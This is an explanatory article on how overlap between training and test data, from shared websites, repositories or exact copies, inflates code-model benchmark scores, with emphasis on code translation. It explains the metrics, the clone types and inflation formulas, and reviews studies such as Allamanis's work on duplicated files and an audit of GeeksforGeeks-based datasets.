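# How shared sources of training and test data inflate benchmark scores for code models

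## What does it mean for training and test data to share a source?

A code model is a language model that reads and writes computer programs. Its developers train it on a large body of existing code, the training set, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts that code well. Evaluators then measure the model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The programs in those tasks form the test set.

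A benchmark score is useful as an estimate of how a model will do on code that people bring to it later. That estimate will be too high if the model can answer the test tasks from memory, so evaluators want test programs that the model has not seen in training. Inflation is the amount by which a benchmark score exceeds what the same model would score on comparable programs it had not seen.

Training and test data have source overlap when both come from the same website, repository (where a software project's code is kept online) or corpus (a ready-made collection of programs or text), even if no program appears in both. Item overlap is narrower and means that a particular test program, or a near copy of it, is in the training data. Researchers use the word "contamination" mostly for item overlap. They also use "data leakage", which Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024) define in *On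 Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* as using information from the test set in training.

Many code models are trained in two stages. Pre-training is general and uses a very large corpus. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller dataset for one task, such as translating Java to C#. CodeBERT, an early code model, was pre-trained on about 6.4 million code snippets, and developers can then fine-tune it for code search on a dataset of about 92,000. With larger models, people mostly skip fine-tuning and give the model the task directly. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds its experiments around this difference in practice.

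Test data can overlap with the data used for either pre-training or fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, researchers usually collect one dataset and split it into a training part, a small validation part for choosing settings, and a test part. These parts share a source, and copies of the same code may appear in more than one part, which Hernández López and colleagues call intra-dataset duplication. The pre-training corpus is a separate dataset, but it and the test set often both come from GitHub, the code-hosting site, so the same code can appear in each (inter-dataset duplication). Outsiders often cannot inspect the pre-training corpus, but they may know the developer's stated training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the model's training data.

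### Translating a program

Code translation converts a program from one programming language to another while keeping its behaviour the same. Organisations need it mainly to move old systems to newer languages, and by hand it is slow: the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent around $750 million and five years converting its platform from COBOL to Java, according to Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*. Most research works at a much smaller scale, one function at a time. Here is a Java function that computes the factorial of a number (for 5, the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, or 120):

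```java
static int factorial(int n) {
    int result = 1;
    for (int i = 2; i <= n; i++) {
        result = result * i;
    }
    return result;
}
```

And here is the same function in Python:

```python
def factorial(n):
    result = 1
    for i in range(2, n + 1):
        result = result * i
    return result
```

The logic is identical and most of the names carry over, but the grammar differs. Only the Java version declares that `n` and `result` are whole numbers. Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the translator has to write `n + 1` where the Java loop has `n`. Two such functions form a parallel pair, which is the same function written in two programming languages. Researchers use these pairs to train or test translation. In a Java to Python test, the model receives the Java function as input, and evaluators compare its output with the Python function, called the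 reference.

### Scoring the output

An evaluator can compare the text of the output with the reference, or run the output and look at what it does. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) call these static and dynamic measures in *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation*.

Exact match, also called "perfect accuracy" or "reference match", is the share of outputs that are identical to the reference. It is the strictest static measure, since an output fails even if it differs only in the name of one variable.

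BLEU, which researchers took over from the translation of human languages, gives partial credit. It is a 0 to 100 score for how many short token sequences an output shares with a reference answer, a token being a unit such as a name, a number or a bracket. The usual version looks at sequences of one to four tokens:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's tokens that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-token sequences, and so on. No token or sequence is counted more often than it occurs in the reference. BP is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

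Suppose a model translates the Java function above but writes `range(2, n)` instead of `range(2, n + 1)`. The loop stops one step early and `factorial(5)` comes out as 24. Leaving line breaks aside, the output has 26 tokens against the reference's 28. All 26 single tokens match, as do 24 of 25 two-token sequences, 22 of 24 three-token sequences and 20 of 23 four-token sequences. The penalty is 0.93, and BLEU is about 87. Now suppose the model writes this instead:

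```python
def factorial(n):
    return 1 if n < 2 else n * factorial(n - 1)
```

This version is recursive, meaning the function calls itself on a smaller number. It returns the right values, and its BLEU score is about 21.

CodeBLEU is an attempt to repair this without running anything. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, define it as a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

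The second part matches single tokens, counting the language's reserved words, such as `int` or `return`, five times as much as other tokens. The third compares syntax trees, the nested structure that a compiler works with, and ignores names. The last compares data flow, a record of which variable each value comes from. By default, each part has a weight of 0.25. In one of the paper's toy examples, the output is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. Its BLEU score is 75.71, but the tree and data-flow parts both score 100, which brings CodeBLEU to 88.04. The data-flow part is meant for the opposite case, where a function returns the wrong variable but has the same tree as the reference. Another variant, CrystalBLEU, ignores the most common token sequences across all code, so an output gets no credit for brackets and semicolons in the usual places.

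All of these still measure similarity to one reference, but a program usually has many correct translations. Lachaux and colleagues therefore introduced computational accuracy, the share of translated programs that give the expected outputs when run on tests. For each function, they wrote a script that runs the reference and the model's translation on the same 10 inputs. The translation counts as correct only if its results match the reference's every time. The first factorial output above fails such a test, and the recursive one passes.

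A passing result is only as informative as the test inputs. For example, one test function takes a string of digits and reports whether the number is divisible by 13. If the inputs were random letters, it could return "false" every time, and a translation that always returned "false" would pass. The inputs therefore have to include strings made only of digits. Running code also takes more work than comparing text, because each language needs its own compiler and tests. Ren and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping a text-based measure. Some evaluators also report the compilation success rate, the share of outputs that compile. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, classify this rate and computational accuracy as correctness metrics, and CodeBLEU as a similarity metric.

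### Degrees of overlap

Suppose the factorial pair above is in a test set. The training data may contain the pair itself or something more distantly related to it. The table lists the kinds of overlap from strongest to weakest.

| Degree | What the training data might contain | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same parallel pair | The Java function together with its Python counterpart | Item overlap |
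| One side of the pair | Only the Java function, or only the Python function | Item overlap |
| Near-duplicate | The Python function with a new comment and `result` renamed to `product` | Item overlap |
| Another solution to the same problem | A recursive factorial from the same website | Source overlap only |
| Other code from the same project | A different function from the same mathematics library | Source overlap only |
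| Other code from the same website | A sorting function posted on the same site | Source overlap only |

The degrees are ordered by how much of the test item the model could have seen. Experiments are needed to determine whether each degree raises a score, and by how much.

Yang and colleagues divide the top two rows more finely. In paired contamination, the pre-training data contains the input together with its matching output. In unpaired contamination, it contains both but in separate places, for instance in different files, with nothing to show that they belong together. In input-only and output-only contamination, it contains just one of the two. Their example of input-only contamination is translation from Java to ArkTS, a language for writing apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. A model's pre-training data may have included a lot of Java, including the very program it has to translate, but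 no ArkTS.

A near-duplicate is code that is highly similar but not identical to other code. It counts as item overlap because a model that has memorised a near-duplicate of a test program has, for practical purposes, memorised the test program. A different solution to the same problem is not item overlap, because the training data then contains the task, and perhaps the problem statement, but not the test solution. If different people wrote the two solutions for unrelated sites, there is no source overlap either, although the training data still contains a solution to the problem.

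Code from one project tends to share names, helper functions and coding style. The search library Lucene, for example, exists in both Java and C#, so it can supply pairs of equivalent functions to both the training and test data. Researchers who want to rule this out split the data by project, so that no project supplies both training and test examples. The last row of the table shows the loosest connection between training and test data. The standard example in code translation research is GeeksforGeeks, a site that publishes coding problems with solutions in several languages.

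Item overlap can also arise without a common source. Programmers copy code between sites, so a test program from one website may already be in a training set collected from another.

### Clone types

Software engineers call two similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types, which *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) describes with examples. For the Python factorial, the types are as follows.

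- **Type 1:** identical apart from spacing, layout and comments. Adding a comment above the loop makes a Type 1 clone.
- **Type 2:** identical in structure, but names, literal values (such as the number 1) or data types may differ as well. Renaming `result` to `product` makes a Type 2 clone.
- **Type 3:** a copy with statements added, removed or changed, on top of any of the differences above. A version that first checks for negative numbers is a Type 3 clone.
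- **Type 4:** code that does the same job through different syntax. The recursive factorial is a Type 4 clone of the loop.

Svajlenko and Roy (2020) caution in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* that only Types 1 and 2 are well defined. Researchers disagree about how much text two fragments must share to count as Type 3, and how similarly they must behave to count as Type 4. For example, bubble sort and merge sort both sort a list, but by quite different methods, and whether they are clones is an open question. Even Type 2 clones can behave differently. If the starting value of `result` in the factorial function is changed from 1 to 0, the new function is a Type 2 clone of the original but returns 0 for every input.

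Near-duplicates, as defined in the table above, are Type 1 and Type 2 clones and the closer Type 3 clones. Hernández López and colleagues search for copies up to Type 3. A Type 4 clone is usually another solution to the same problem, so the border between Types 3 and 4 roughly separates item overlap from source overlap alone. That border is vague, so two studies that draw it in different places can report different amounts of overlap for the same data.

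The translation benchmark G-TransEval also uses the labels "type 1" to "type 4", but they are not clone types. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation* (Jiao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses them to sort translation tasks by what a translator has to know. Type 1 requires only swapping tokens, such as replacing C++'s `INT_MIN` with Java's `Integer.MIN_VALUE`. Type 2 requires a change of grammar, as in the factorial pair above. Type 3 requires finding the equivalent library call, such as Java's `peek()` for C++'s `top()`. Type 4 requires a different algorithm, such as computing a factorial with recursion in Java instead of a loop in C++. Roy and Cordy illustrate their own Type IV with the same contrast, which makes the two scales easy to confuse. Clone types describe how closely two pieces of code resemble each other, while G-TransEval types describe how far a program is from its own translation.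 A Type 1 clone of a test program in the training data is therefore a serious case of item overlap, whereas a type 1 task in G-TransEval is an easy translation task.

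## How does a shared source raise a score?

Suppose that a model saw a share p of a benchmark's test items in training. Its score is a weighted average of two accuracies:

score = p × A_seen + (1 − p) × A_new

Here A_seen is the share of the seen items that the model gets right, and A_new is the same for the rest. A hypothetical model that saw 30% of the items, and solves 90% of those and 50% of the new ones, scores 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62%. A second model that saw none of the items and solves 55% of both groups scores 55%, seven points lower, even though it is better on new code.

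The 40-point gap between seen and new items is not the inflation, because the seen items may simply be easier. Inflation depends on a third number, A_0, which is the accuracy the model would have had on the seen items if it had never seen them:

inflation = p × (A_seen − A_0)

If the seen items are as hard as the rest, A_0 is 50% and the inflation is 12 points. If they are easier, and the model would have solved 70% of them without exposure, the inflation is 6 points. In that case, the model's overall score without exposure would be 56%, about the same as its rival's.

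There is some evidence that easy items are more likely to turn up in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for equivalents of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces, and found that easier problems were more likely to have an equivalent. To estimate A_0, researchers therefore need a model that was never trained on the items.

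### Comparing with a model that never saw the items

Most of the evidence comes from code generation, in which a model writes a program from a short English description. The two main benchmarks in this work are HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems, and MBPP, which has 500 in its test set.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public corpora, The Stack and The Pile, for the benchmarks' reference solutions. They counted an item as seen if a program in the corpus matched its solution perfectly, in either text or syntax. The Stack contained matches for 104 of the 500 MBPP problems. StarCoderBase-15.5B, trained on The Stack, solves 71.2% of those 104 problems and 33.8% of the other 396. With p = 20.8%, the formula gives its overall score of 41.6%.

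For comparison, Riddell and colleagues used CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on The Pile. They found matches in The Pile for only 2 of the 104 problems. CodeGen-NL solves 11.5% of the 104 and 19.6% of the whole benchmark, or about 22% of the other 396. So these problems were harder than average for a model that had not seen them. If that also holds for StarCoderBase, its A_0 is below 33.8%, and at least 7.8 of its 41.6 points are inflation.

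The comparison is imperfect because CodeGen-NL is a weaker model and may find different problems hard. The matching also let in some false positives, such as a "perfect" match between a function that counts values of zero or below and one that counts values of zero or above. The method hardly works on HumanEval because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in The Pile also have one in The Stack, so both models had seen mostly the same problems.

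An experiment can avoid the differences between models by comparing copies of the same one. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 new tasks in Python and the database language SQL. Each task leaves one value open, such as a threshold, and offers four candidates. The correct candidate is recorded only in a private list and can't be inferred from the task, so a model that has not learned the list should be right 25% of the time. Singh then fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. For every task, one copy had been trained on the answer and the other had not, so the task's difficulty doesn't affect the comparison.

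Exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and language, by 3.22 to 10.66 points. The largest gain was for Gemma 4 31B on SQL, from 25.01% to 35.67%. Accuracy still rose when Singh reworded the tasks (by 3.21 to 10.31 points) or renamed the tables and fields in them (by 2.80 to 5.60 points). These gains correspond to A_seen − A_0, so the inflation of a whole benchmark would be p times as large. Singh cautions that they come from deliberate fine-tuning on a multiple-choice task and do not estimate the average effect of test items that end up in web data by accident.

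### From stored answers to familiar names

The most direct way is for the model to recall a memorized answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which are models straight out of pre-training that continue whatever text they get. They gave each model a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next problems in test-set order, with their reference solutions and a typo ("examble") from one description. It reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval problems with their exact solutions. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, and the other two models less than 10%.

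Qin and colleagues also recomputed the scores with every reproduced item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks, most of them not about code, falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last among the four models. This drop doesn't estimate inflation, because the method sets A_seen to zero for the reproduced items, as if the model could not have solved any of them by itself. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score drops from 100 to 3.66, which can hardly be its real ability.

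Having seen a solution in training does not always help a model. Riddell and colleagues found problems that StarCoderBase failed even though programs similar to the solution appeared ten or more times in its training data. In one problem, the task is to find the closest number smaller than n, and the solution returns n − 1. Such code is common, so the model may never have connected it with this description. Yang and colleagues would call this output-only contamination, since the solution is in the training data but the question is not.

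Exposure to test items can also change a model's answer without making it copy the reference solution. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao et al. (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on a quarter of the items in two benchmarks and examined two of those items closely. The model's code moved closer to the reference solution on both, but only one of the two wrong answers became correct.

Near copies and reworded versions of test problems raise scores less than exact copies do on the problems they match, but they may help more on other problems. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a set of MBPP problems and tested it on both halves. The model solved 46.4% before fine-tuning. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the half it had trained on and by 2.4 points on the other half. Rewritten versions of the same problems raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points. The standard error of each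 score is about 3.5 points, so the 7.2-point gain is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that the model mostly learns particular answers from exact copies and learns something about the kind of problem from rewritten ones.

Some of that gain may be real learning. The rewritten problems also raised the model's score on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, as one would expect if it had become better at short Python problems in general. But Olmo 3's original training data already contained an equivalent of every MBPP problem, so none of these problems was fully new to it. Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on examples that resembled the MBPP problems in topic but were not equivalent to them. Accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, well within the margin of error.

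Shared names, libraries and templates can also raise a score, even when the training data contains no copy of any test item. Suppose a model trains on some functions from the search library Lucene and then has to translate others from Java to C#. It has already learned the project's class names, its helper functions and how its C# version usually renders a Java construct. This raises its BLEU score, because each correct name adds to the matching token sequences even if the logic of the translation is wrong. What the model learned from Lucene helps little on a project with different names and helpers.

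Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, name these looser connections. Contamination is "direct" if the training data contains the test item itself, in any form. It is "derivative" if the training data contains the material from which someone wrote the item, and "distributional" if it contains only many examples of the same pattern. Keeping the test items private prevents direct contamination but not the other two kinds. For example, if a benchmark author based new problems on a public coding website and never published them, a model trained on the website would still have an advantage.

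Angulo and colleagues see distributional contamination as changing what a score measures rather than inflating it, since the model can follow a familiar template where the evaluator meant to test reasoning. For code, the distinction depends partly on who will use the model. A model's familiarity with Lucene's conventions helps someone who works on Lucene, and counts as inflation only when readers use the score to predict how the model will perform on other projects.

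### Synthetic data and model selection

Test items can also influence a model by routes that a search of its original training data would miss. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) discusses three sources of contamination: direct leakage, synthetic data and model selection.

Direct leakage is hard to avoid. A search of GitHub found every HumanEval problem at least 43 times, with a median of 99, and many of the hits were exact copies. Developers filter their training data mostly by looking for identical stretches of text, so changing a few names can be enough to get a copy past the filter. Problems can also leak later, through testing. When outsiders test a commercial model, they send the benchmark to the company that runs it, and the company may train the next version on a sample of its traffic.

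Matton and colleagues also gave a commercial model the beginnings of HumanEval problems, cut off before the full task. One prompt gave the function's name, `is_happy`, and stopped partway through the sentence that states the task. The model completed the sentence and added the benchmark's definition of a happy string, which must have at least three letters, with any three consecutive letters all different. The model is very unlikely to have produced that definition from the prompt alone.

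Synthetic data is training material written by another model. Developers typically collect programming questions, have models write answers and tests, and keep the answers that pass. If the questions resemble a benchmark, so does the resulting dataset. Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval with evol-instruct, a widely used synthetic dataset of about 110,000 questions, and found a closely matching question for most HumanEval problems. One HumanEval problem asks for the number of stones in each level of a pile, where each level has the next odd or even number. The dataset contains the same problem with one extra option. It also contains another HumanEval problem with the description reworded and the programming language changed to C++.

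To see whether this matters, Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of Command R, a model made by their employer, Cohere. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. They had written a new benchmark, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), and annotators had checked that its 161 problems were not easy to find online. The model's LBPP score did not change.

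This is consistent with leakage, but difficulty could also explain it. Annotators wrote the LBPP problems to be hard and kept only those that a strong model could not solve. Training on easy problems might raise a model's scores on easy benchmarks but not on hard ones, even without leakage. Matton and colleagues do not establish how evol-instruct came to resemble HumanEval. The number of short, self-contained programming problems is limited, so a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without anyone copying a benchmark.

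Model selection can inflate a score even if no test item enters the training data. During training, developers save many versions of a model, and they may release the one that does best on HumanEval. Matton and colleagues liken this to p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Suppose ten versions would all solve 70% of problems like those in HumanEval. With 164 problems, chance alone moves each score by about 3.6 points in either direction. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would on average be about 75.5%. The real effect is always upward but smaller than this, because versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems.

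Matton and colleagues also ranked 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on HumanEval and on LBPP. Mistral Large fell from first to fifth and Claude 3 Haiku from eighth to fourteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. Every model scored lower on LBPP, but LBPP is harder by design, so the drop doesn't measure inflation. The changes in rank are better evidence but still weak, because many of the models are only a few points apart, which is within chance variation on 161 problems, and the two sets of scores correlate strongly overall. Riddell and colleagues removed the seen items from each benchmark and found no change in the order of their three models.

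### Allamanis's study of duplicated files

The founding study of this problem, *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018), predates all of these models. Other researchers had already found that GitHub is full of near-identical files. At the time, researchers usually reported scores from a random split of one large set of files, and Allamanis examined how the copies affected those scores.

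The usual way of estimating a score assumes that the data points are drawn independently from the code that the tool will be used on. Copied files break this assumption. If a test file is a copy of a training file, the model's success on it is weak evidence of how the model will do on new code.

Allamanis splits a measured score into two parts:

f̂ = (1 − d) × f̄ + d × β

Here f̂ is the average over all files in a dataset. The unbiased part, f̄, is the average with each distinct file counted once. The duplication bias, β, is the average over the surplus copies only. The duplication factor, d, is the share of files that are surplus copies, or (N − U) / N for a dataset of N files with U distinct files.

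Suppose a test set has ten files. Four are identical, and the model is 90% accurate on them. The other six are all different, and the model is 50% accurate on each. The set has seven different files, so three of the ten are duplicates and d is 0.3. The unbiased average, which counts each different file once, is (90 + 6 × 50) / 7, or 55.7%. The accuracy on the duplicates, β, is 90%, so the measured score is 0.7 × 55.7 + 0.3 × 90 = 66%.

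The duplication factor d measures repeats within one dataset, while p, introduced at the start of this section, is the share of test items that also occur in the training data. In the example, d is 0.3 even if the model saw none of the ten files in training. A test set without repeats has a d of zero, but p could still be 100%.

What a copy does depends on where the random split puts it. Allamanis distinguishes three cases:

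- **In-train duplicates** are copies within the training set. They make the model give too much weight to some files.
- **In-test duplicates** are copies within the test set. They make some files count several times in the score, which can raise or lower it.
- **Cross-set duplicates** have copies in both sets. They reward memory, so Allamanis expects them to push the score up. They are a form of item overlap.

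#### Ten corpora

Allamanis then looked for near-duplicates in ten published datasets, using a tool that compares the names and literal values in each pair of files. None of the 200 matched pairs checked by hand, from two of the datasets, was a false match. The creators of all ten datasets had already tried to remove exact copies. The last column of the table gives the expected share of test items that have a copy in the training data if a random 60% of the dataset is used for training. This is the closest figure here to p.

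| Dataset | Unit | Surplus copies (d) | Test items with a copy in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java-Small | File | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Python-150k | File | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Python docstrings v1 | Function | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| C#-19 | File | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Java-Large | File | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Python Autocomplete | Function | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| JavaScript-150k | File | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | File | 24.8% | 29.6% |
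| Python docstrings v2 | Function | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Concode (Java) | Function | 68.7% | 77.8% |

The share with a copy in training is higher than d in every row, although Allamanis describes it as smaller. It is higher because d leaves out one file from each group of copies. For a pair of identical files, d counts only one, or 50%, but if either file lands in the test set, the other has a 60% chance of being in training.

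Small datasets from a few selected projects had the fewest duplicates. Datasets of single functions are not directly comparable with datasets of whole files, and Allamanis suspects that splitting the file datasets into functions would reveal more duplicates. Many of the near-duplicates in JavaScript-150k were different versions of the same file, or configuration files that differed only in their settings.

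#### The experiments

For the main experiment, Allamanis trained a small neural network on JavaScript-150k to predict the next token in a file, as a code completion tool does. Half of the files went to training, 10% to validation and 40% to testing, and the results are averages over five random splits. The training data kept its duplicates, as in most research at the time. Allamanis then tested the same model with and without the test files that had a copy in the training data. Both tests excluded duplicates within the test set.

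The model predicted 55.1% of tokens correctly with the copies in the test set and 49.1% without them. Its accuracy on identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables and functions, fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. Brackets and reserved words follow general rules that a model can learn from any code, but a rare name is hard to predict unless the model has seen it before.

Allamanis repeated the comparison with four published models, one again on code completion and three on other tasks. The table also includes the main experiment.

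| Task (model) | Measure | With copies | Without copies | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code completion (small neural network) | Accuracy, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% | 10.9% |
| | Accuracy, identifiers | 17.7% | 8.6% | 51.4% |
| Code completion (PHOG) | Accuracy, identifiers | 61.43% | 48.94% | 20.3% |
| | Accuracy, text strings | 43.89% | 25.62% | 41.6% |
| Naming variables (JsNice) | Accuracy | 55.04% | 34.44% | 37.4% |
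| Naming functions (code2vec) | F1 (combines precision and recall) | 50.98% | 44.71% | 12.3% |
| Describing functions in English (Seq2Seq) | BLEU | 13.86 | 12.32 | 11.1% |

All the scores fell, but by very different amounts, even where duplication rates were similar. About 24% of test files in both JavaScript-150k and Java-Large have a copy in the training data, yet JsNice lost 37.4% of its accuracy on JavaScript-150k, while code2vec lost only 12.3% of its F1 score on Java-Large. The size of the inflation therefore depends on the task, the measure and the model as well as the duplication rate.

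Larger models may gain more from duplicated data. When Allamanis increased the size of the small network's internal representations, the gap between its scores with and without duplicates widened. A comparison on duplicated data can therefore favour a model that memorises more over one that does better on new code.

These drops do not measure inflation alone, because the two tests used different files. Configuration files and standard boilerplate may be easy for any model, in which case removing them would lower the score even if the model had never seen them. Allamanis did not test an unexposed model on the duplicated files, so the experiments give no value for A_0. But the gap widens in larger networks, which suggests that memorization accounts for part of the difference.

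Allamanis also trained models on data without duplicates, and most did slightly better on the duplicate-free test than when trained with duplicates. For example, the F1 score of code2vec rose from 44.71% to 46.04%. The models may have improved because they no longer used capacity to learn the copies. The exception was JsNice, which fell from 34.44% to 29.41%, perhaps because it had less data to learn from.

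#### When duplicates belong in the test

Removing duplicates is not always right, so Allamanis advises first asking what code the tool will be used on. For example, a programmer who wants to reuse a file copies it whole instead of retyping it, so a code completion tool rarely has to complete duplicated code. Its test set should therefore not contain duplicates.

JsNice, by contrast, replaces shortened or scrambled names in JavaScript code with readable ones. Its creators told Allamanis that people often submit code bundled with various versions of common libraries, and that the service has to recognise them all. Allamanis agreed that for this use the duplicates belong in the data, and that a test without them would be less realistic. The same may apply to a company that wants to translate an old system containing copies of public libraries.

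## How much do translation benchmarks built from one programming website overlap?

Few people write the same program in more than one language, so parallel pairs are scarce. GeeksforGeeks, a tutorial and interview-preparation site, often posts solutions to a coding problem in several languages, and the versions usually follow the same algorithm. Researchers have therefore used its solutions both to train and to test translation models.

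Training and test sets can both come entirely from GeeksforGeeks without containing all the same programs. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compared one such pair and found about 30% of the test functions in the training data.

### The datasets

The oldest of these datasets is the test set that Lachaux and colleagues built in 2020 for their translation model, TransCoder. They report 852 functions, each in C++, Java and Python, but Davis (2020), in *The test set for the TransCoder system*, found 868 in the published files, and Fan and colleagues list 948. Lachaux and colleagues generated the test scripts automatically and kept only those that the reference function passed within 10 seconds. This left 466 C++, 481 Java and 463 Python functions with working tests, plus a validation set of about 230 per language. The dataset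 has no training part because they trained TransCoder on other code.

CoST and the much larger XLCoST followed in 2022. For Java and Python, XLCoST comes already split into 8,991 pairs of programs for training, 471 for validation and 882 for testing. It also cuts each program into snippets at the comments and pairs each snippet with its translation, which gives 77,759 training pairs for the same two languages.

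Two other datasets come only partly from GeeksforGeeks. AVATAR has Java and Python solutions from several programming sites, many of them contest sites. G-TransEval, which sorts translation tasks by difficulty, combines functions from the TransCoder test set with others from a Java and C# dataset, according to *TIT* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

The newest version of the TransCoder functions is TransCoder-Uni. In *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found many errors and inconsistencies in the original pairs and corrected them by hand, ending with 568 functions per language. Researchers call this the "cleaned" TransCoder set, but the cleaning fixed faulty pairs and did not address overlap.

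| Dataset | Languages | Size | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransCoder test set (2020) | C++, Java, Python | 852 functions | Testing |
| AVATAR (2021) | Java, Python | 7,780 pairs, as used by Jiang and colleagues | Training and testing |
| CoST (2022) | C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Python, PHP | 1,625 problems | Training and testing |
| XLCoST (2022) | Same as CoST | 11,265 problems | Mostly training |
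| G-TransEval (2023) | C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Python | 400 problems | Mostly testing |
| TransCoder-Uni (2024) | C++, Java, Python | 568 functions | Testing |

The functions in the TransCoder set are short and simple. Davis found that the Python versions average about 11 lines and that no example in any language defines a class. Of the first 100 Java functions, 45 use only features that a beginner would learn in the first month.

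Davis also prints one function in all three languages. The Java and C++ versions match character for character except in the declaration and the two lines that print the result. A model trained on only the Java version of such a function has already been trained on most of the C++ version. Overlap on one side of a pair may therefore help almost as much as overlap on both, at least between these two languages.

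### The PPOCoder audit

Shojaee and colleagues' method, PPOCoder, uses reinforcement learning to train a code model. A translation the model writes receives a higher reward if it compiles and if its syntax tree and data flow resemble those of the reference translation. Shojaee and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5, an existing code model, on XLCoST before applying PPOCoder.

The researchers had no unit tests for the XLCoST pairs, so they could report only compilation rates and CodeBLEU on that dataset. To measure computational accuracy, they used the TransCoder functions, which have tests but are too few to train on. Because both datasets come from GeeksforGeeks, they checked whether any of the test functions were also in the XLCoST training data.

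| | C++ | Java | Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions with unit tests | 466 | 481 | 463 |
| Also in the XLCoST training data | 137 | 169 | 139 |
| Share | 29.4% | 35.1% | 30.0% |
| Functions left | 329 | 312 | 324 |

Even when the sources overlapped completely, about two thirds of the test functions had no match. The overlap in the other third is probably serious because XLCoST is a parallel dataset, so a model that trained on one of these functions most likely saw its translation too.

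Shojaee and colleagues don't explain what counted as a match, so the 30% is hard to interpret. If they required identical code, the functions they kept may include near-duplicates of training functions. If they matched by problem, some of the functions they removed may have been different solutions to the same problems, which would be source overlap only. They also trained only on XLCoST programs that compile (4,811 of the 8,991 Java and Python training pairs), and they don't say whether they searched this subset or the whole training set for matches. If they searched the whole set, the model may never have trained on some of the matched functions.

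They removed the overlapping functions from the test and scored both models on the rest. The table gives computational accuracy.

| Direction | CodeT5 | CodeT5 with PPOCoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C++ to Java | 39.9% | 72.1% |
| C++ to Python | 36.8% | 57.1% |
| Java to C++ | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Java to Python | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Python to C++ | 26.1% | 39.0% |
| Python to Java | 15.9% | 51.1% |

Shojaee and colleagues published no scores on the full test set, so their audit shows how many test functions the models could have seen, but not how much the overlap would have inflated the scores.

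The overlap counts limit how far the unfiltered scores could have risen. From C++ to Java, 35.1% of the test functions overlap. If the PPOCoder model had solved all of these, its score on all 481 functions would have been 0.649 × 72.1 + 0.351 × 100 = 81.9%, or 9.8 points above the published figure. The possible rise is larger for a weaker model. Plain CodeT5 scores 15.9% from Python to Java, and the same calculation gives 45.4%, a rise of 29.5 points.

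These are upper limits, and the real change could be negative if the overlapping functions are unusually hard. Measuring the inflation would require fine-tuning a second copy of the model on XLCoST without the overlapping programs to get A_0, the accuracy without exposure.

The filtered scores are also not directly comparable with other models' scores on the full set. For example, TransCoder's 60.9% from C++ to Java covers all 481 functions, while PPOCoder's 72.1% covers only 312 of them.

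### What the remaining functions still share

The functions left after removing the matches still come from the same site as the training data, so a model can learn the site's coding conventions from other solutions posted there.

One such habit concerns very large numbers. A Java `int` has a maximum value, so a factorial function that returns one gives wrong answers once the result exceeds it. Python integers have no such limit, so a Python translation can either copy Java's wrong answers or give the right ones. GeeksforGeeks authors write ordinary Python, which gives the right ones.

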